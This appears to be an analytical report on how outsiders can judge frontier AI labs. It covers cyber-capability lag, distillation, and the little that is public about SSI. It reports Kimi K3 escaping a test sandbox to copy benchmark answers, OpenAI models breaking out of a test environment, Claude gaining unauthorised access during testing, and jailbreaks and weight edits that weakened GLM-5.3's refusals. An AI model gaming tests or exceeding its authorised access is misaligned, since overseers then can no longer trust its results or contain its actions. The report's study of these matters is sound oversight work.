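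A lag in cyber capability is also weak evidence of the lag in other dangerous capabilities. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its study about anything other than cyber capability. Measuring the lag for biological weapons would require separate tests that check whether a model's answers are correct, and CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 did not check this.

### Copying and remembered answers

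A lab can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already worked out how to solve the problems, so the lab needs only the solutions. Distillation also makes compute a worse guide to capability, because the lab's total leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model.

The extent to which smaller labs distill other companies' models is disputed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude on a large scale, and Kratsios has made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, according to Business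 Standard. The accusers all either compete with the labs or work for a government that wants to stay ahead of them, so their claims should be treated with caution, though they may be correct.

If distillation explains much of the recent narrowing, the lag could grow again once American companies get better at blocking it. GLM-5.3 is weak evidence against counting on the lag to grow. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had trouble copying it directly, yet within five months GLM-5.3 matched its ability to build attacks. Z.ai could still have learned from another strong model that was easier to access.

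Measured lags can also shrink without the models catching up, because a model trained later has had more chance to learn the answers to public tests. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. Help Net Security reports that memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes the code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, but in a comparison between an April model and an August one, the August model may have had four more months of published solutions to learn from.

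Some models look up benchmark answers instead of working them out. When the research company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3's defensive skills, the supposedly isolated test system could still send requests to the internet. The model discovered this, found the benchmark's solutions on GitHub and used them, Business Standard reports. An evaluator who recorded only the final score would have overrated Kimi K3 and underestimated its lag. Nothing suggests that this happened in the government tests, but it is a good reason to check how a model got its answers before concluding that it has caught up.

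### Capability arrives without its safeguards

Even an accurate forecast covers only what a model will be able to do, not who will have access to it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. GLM-5.3 became similarly capable of building attacks, and soon anyone could download it.

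Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Filters on the closed models may explain part of that difference, as in CAISI's comparison. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and that it kept most of its ordinary abilities.

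The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash also needs watching because Z.ai released it without the two-week wait. Anthropic gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working attack. According to Kumari, this cost $20.40 and took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Lag studies usually track each lab's strongest model, so they can miss a cheaper version that is already capable enough to cause harm.

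Forecasts are most useful to an assessor before a launch. When AISI published its lag estimate in July, outsiders could have expected an open model with some of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities within about four months. They could have asked Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek which tests they would run before releasing such a model. A lab that had no answer would have been easier to judge than one that had published nothing about a weaker model.

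## Labs without a released model: staff, press and incident reports

Some labs have no model for outsiders to test and no published accounts. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 research start-ups founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had launched a commercial product, so at least 19 had not. Slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations. To judge how safely such a lab works, outsiders have to rely on its own statements and on what staff, investors, rivals and reporters reveal.

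### What is public about Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to build a superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people at a broad range of intellectual tasks. Two years later the company had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

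Even SSI's funding is hard to establish. SiliconANGLE puts the total at more than $7 billion, while Singh gives The Economist's figure of $8 billion. Most of that came from the chip company Nvidia in July 2026. The two companies announced the deal without giving a price, and CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* attributes the $5 billion figure to one person briefed on it. Safe Superintelligence's news page, *Updates* (2025), listed only two items in the company's first 18 months: Gross's departure and a $1 billion fundraising, about an eighth of The Economist's total.

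The public knows even less about SSI's compute. Nvidia (2026) announced that the deal would increase SSI's compute by "an order of magnitude", or about tenfold, but gave no starting figure. SSI might be going from 2,000 chips to 20,000, or from 20,000 to 200,000. With chips as fast as those DeepSeek used for V3, and the same 35% utilisation, 20,000 chips would take about five and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, and 200,000 would take about 17 days. Newer chips would be faster. SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, so a count of its Nvidia chips wouldn't have revealed its earlier compute either.

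SSI's staff grew from about 20 in 2025 to more than 50 by August 2026, according to press reports. The Decoder quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI's research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", but he hasn't explained which aspects or how the company uses them.

Safe Superintelligence's safety plan is a single sentence on its website, which says the company will advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The company doesn't explain how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or what it would do if safety fell behind. A safety framework would cover both points, at least in writing.

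SSI's release plans have also changed. The company first said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Under that plan, outsiders could not have tested an SSI model until it was already more capable than people. But the Marketing AI Institute reports that Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that even this "straight shot" would involve a gradual release. That would let outsiders test weaker versions first.

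One part of the interview is titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment". If the model keeps learning after release, results from launch-day tests would soon be out of date. Testers would have to repeat their tests regularly, and two customers might end up with models that behave differently.

### The six questions

SSI has given no full answer to any of the six questions that an assessor would ask about a lab.

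| Question | What is public about SSI |
|---|---|
| What can its models do? | No scores; Sutskever says the research is "worthy of scaling up" |
| What do they refuse? | Nothing |
| What has the company tested? | Nothing beyond its stated aim of keeping safety ahead |
| How does it secure the weights? | Reported precautions against leaks by visitors and staff |
| How does it use its models internally? | Nothing |
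| Who can stop a release? | The technical team reports to Sutskever, the chief executive; nothing on who could overrule him |

According to JNS, job candidates at SSI must put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before they enter the office. The company also discourages employees from naming it on LinkedIn. These precautions suggest that SSI takes secrecy seriously, but they don't show whether it could keep a skilled hacker out of the servers that hold its models.

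Nvidia knows more about SSI than the public does. It invested after "obtaining rare access" to SSI's research, and its announcement describes the aim of that research as a "robustly aligned" AI, meaning one that reliably acts as people intend. But Nvidia doesn't say that it examined any safety tests. It also sells the chips that SSI will use, so it can profit from the partnership whether or not SSI's methods are safe. CNA reports that the deal came together within weeks. The investment is reasonable evidence that a well-informed company finds SSI's research promising, but very weak evidence about SSI's precautions.

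### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is a useful comparison because it raised billions early but has a product. Singh reports that it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It sells access to Tinker, a platform customers use to adapt AI models to their own purposes.

Outsiders can learn something about Thinking Machines' safeguards by using Tinker, its platform for training models. A tester with an account could try to train a model to answer dangerous questions and see whether the company stops the job or closes the account. This would help show whether the company refuses harmful uses of the platform, but it wouldn't reveal what the company's own unreleased models can do or how its engineers use them.

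Thinking Machines' plans for compute are also more specific than SSI's. Nvidia announced that the company would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. If each chip used two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking (a rough guess), a gigawatt would power about 500,000 chips. Some of them would serve customers, so an assessor can't work out the lab's training compute from this figure. The assessor can still infer that Thinking Machines expects to work on a very large scale, whereas "an order of magnitude" could describe a cluster of almost any size.

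### What staff can reveal

Job advertisements can show that a lab is trying to hire people to test its models. An advertisement for a biosecurity specialist, for example, suggests that the lab plans to examine biological risks. But the lab may never fill the post, and a lab that doesn't advertise may still hire someone it already knows. SSI's website has a link for applicants but lists no roles on its main page. An assessor who searched LinkedIn for SSI's safety staff would probably undercount them, because the company discourages employees from naming it.

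Research papers are better evidence because they show finished work. A lab that publishes a careful method for detecting deception in models must employ or work with people who can do such research, though it might not use the method on its own models. SSI's lack of papers is weak evidence that it lacks such people, since it keeps its other research secret too.

Job titles can also mislead readers about who does safety work. SSI says it works on safety and capabilities "in tandem", so the people who check its models may be the ones who build them. That could help, because they understand the models best, or it could leave nobody whose main job is to find faults. SiliconANGLE reports that Sutskever led a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling superintelligence. That is evidence that he cares about the problem, but it doesn't show that SSI has tested anything.

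SSI has about 50 employees and has raised about $160 million for each of them, so a shortage of money can't explain any lack of safety staff. A shortage of people is more plausible, because five full-time testers would make up a tenth of the company, although it could also pay outside specialists.

Current and former employees can describe things that no public document contains, such as a test that managers cancelled. But some insiders' warnings are general and don't describe a particular lab's practices. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also argued that the major companies were doing too little. His warning carries weight because he worked at two of them, but an assessor would learn more from a narrower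 statement, such as which test a company skipped and when.

A small lab has fewer people who could speak up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee who knows about a serious safety problem has a 1% chance of telling the public. The chance that at least one of them does is about 87% if 200 people know, but only about 5% if five know.

Silence from a small staff should therefore reassure an outsider less than silence from a large one. An assessor who starts with a 50% chance that the lab has a serious problem should lower it to about 12% after hearing nothing from the 200, but only to about 49% after hearing nothing from the five. Employees at a small lab may be even less willing to talk than this suggests, because their managers could easily work out who did.

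Whistleblowing channels could make staff more likely to speak up, especially if the reports go to someone outside the company. But the AI Safety Index, which includes questions about such channels, does not cover SSI, and California's new whistleblower protections may not apply to anyone there if the company has no dedicated safety staff.

SSI's most prominent departure shows how little the public may learn when someone leaves. Gross, its former chief executive, joined Meta in 2025. SSI's message said that he had been winding down his time at the company and thanked him for his early contributions. It gave no reason for his departure, which may have had nothing to do with safety.

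### Reporters and investors

Reporters have revealed more about SSI than the company has, including the size of its staff and its rules for visitors. All of this came from unnamed people who knew the company. Their accounts cover how SSI guards its ideas and raises money, but not its safety tests. Reporters may not have asked about those tests, or their sources may not have known.

Several articles can also rest on one source. JNS and The Decoder both take details about SSI from the Wall Street Journal, so they don't independently confirm those details. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported an earlier investment in 2025 on the word of one person. An assessor should count the people who independently supplied a fact, who may be far fewer than the articles reporting it.

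In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, expected its first model within days. No news of a launch had followed by early October. Baker may have known of a plan that SSI then delayed, but he also stood to gain from excitement about the company.

The same Globes article describes a post by a University of Toronto researcher who had tried an impressive model but did not name the company that made it. Globes suggests the model may have been SSI's. An assessor who recorded the post as evidence of SSI's capabilities could be assessing another company's model.

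Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. SSI says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. If Globes is right, that insulation is weaker than the company claims. The terms of SSI's investments, especially whether any investor can force a launch, would help settle this, but they are not public.

### Anthropic's accusations of copying

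Rivals sometimes see things that reporters can't. Anthropic, for example, has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude. Anthropic runs Claude's servers, so it can look for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions. Linking those accounts to a particular lab is harder, and outsiders don't have the records needed to check such a link.

Anthropic also has a clear interest in being believed. It has asked officials to consider restricting open models, and they might be more willing to do so if they thought Chinese developers had copied American models. This is a good reason to want independent evidence, though Anthropic would have the same interest if the accusation were true.

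The labs' replies do little to settle these claims. DeepSeek's denial in its *Nature* supplement covered OpenAI's models but not Claude, and Moonshot has not answered the separate claim about banned chips. A lab might ignore such claims because they are true, because it sees no benefit in arguing publicly, or because a full answer would reveal its methods.

If Anthropic is right, the copying would count against these labs' honesty but reveal much less about their safety work. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up some of Claude's refusals, or mainly its programming skills if the lab asked only about programming. Testing the finished model is a better way to judge its safety.

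Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 deserve more trust than its accusations of copying, even though it has the same interest in both, because anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat the tests.

### Why a clean record means little

Counting known accidents would be a simple way to compare labs, and by that measure the largest companies did very badly in 2026. CBS News reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and later used the websites of two US government agencies. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

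But the public knows about many of these cases because the developers looked for them and reported them. OpenAI described what its models had done on the government websites, and Anthropic published an account of Claude's break-ins. A lab that didn't keep records of its agents' actions could have had the same accidents without knowing.

Most of the evidence about smaller labs has come from outsiders. For example, Frontier Security caught Moonshot's Kimi K3 looking up benchmark answers online, but this was in an outside test, so it doesn't show what the model has done inside Moonshot. Z.ai itself disclosed that GLM-5.3's cyber skills had surprised it, but nobody has reported that the model used those skills to break into anything.

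The number of public incidents depends on three things:

public incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose two labs each have 20 incidents in a year. The first detects 80% of them and discloses half of those, so the public hears of eight. The second detects 10% and discloses a tenth of those, so each incident has a 1% chance of becoming public, and there is an 82% chance that the public hears of none. The second lab would then look much safer, although both had the same number of incidents.

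A lab with no publicly reported incidents may still have had some. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate, and each has a chance d of becoming public, a record of zero is compatible with an average of up to about 3/d incidents, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is between seven and eight incidents for a lab where d is 40%, but about 300 where d is 1%, so a record of zero at the second lab rules out almost nothing.

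The number of incidents also depends on how much work a lab's agents do. A lab that runs 50 times as many agents as another would have about 50 times as many accidents if both were equally careful. A fair comparison would divide incidents by hours of agent activity, but labs rarely publish those hours. SSI's lack of reported incidents could mean that it is careful, runs few agents, doesn't monitor them, or doesn't disclose what it finds.

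Decisions not to release a model are also easier to see at a large company. CBS News reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and OpenAI then explained it. If SSI shelved a model for the same reason, outsiders would probably never hear of it, so they couldn't give SSI credit for its caution.

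### The case for keeping early research secret

A lab that hasn't released a model has no customers whom the model could harm, and strangers can't use the model to plan a cyberattack unless they steal it. A long safety report from a company with 20 employees and an untested idea might describe experiments that the company will abandon within a month.

Such a lab may also have little besides its ideas. The Decoder (2025) reports that Sutskever has ideas about how models could learn more efficiently, but says it is no longer possible to discuss such things freely. If the ideas are right, a larger company could copy them and scale them up first. Safety is another argument for secrecy, because publishing a faster way to build powerful AI gives it to careless developers as well as careful ones.

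These are good reasons to keep research methods private but weaker reasons to say nothing about safety, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that do sensitive work inside a lab, such as writing research code, generating training data or testing other models. A model with unintended goals could distort the lab's safety research, hide flaws in its software or corrupt the data that trains the next model. Someone could also steal the model, or an employee could misuse it.

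How serious these risks are depends on what the model can do and what the lab allows it to do. A weak model that answers questions in an isolated system is unlikely to cause much harm, but a strong agent that can change the training code overnight could. SSI's secrecy was therefore easier to defend in 2025 than it will be once the company has ten times as much compute, unless it gives outsiders a way to tell which kind of model it has.

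A lab could answer many safety questions without giving away its ideas. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose what kinds of tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. They also want developers to explain which uses they prohibit and how they have tested their safeguards. For example, SSI could say whether a person reviews every change an agent makes to the company's training code, without describing the code.

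Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of how a lab divides its compute could reveal its strategy, and that rivals could speed up if they learned of a large shift towards internal research. They propose publishing only general summaries of this information and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that independent auditors should be able to examine private records, interview staff and assess how a company uses models internally. They think published documents alone can't justify trust, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential. Such access can help uncover faults. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several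 new vulnerabilities.

Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance that an audit can provide, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels impossible for now, so an auditor would still have to take some of SSI's statements on trust. An audit can also go out of date within weeks if the company changes its models or how it uses them.

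The need to protect its ideas doesn't prevent SSI from accepting an audit of this kind. The company has already shown its research to Nvidia, which sells chips to many of SSI's competitors. A safety auditor would need access to different records but could work under similar confidentiality terms.
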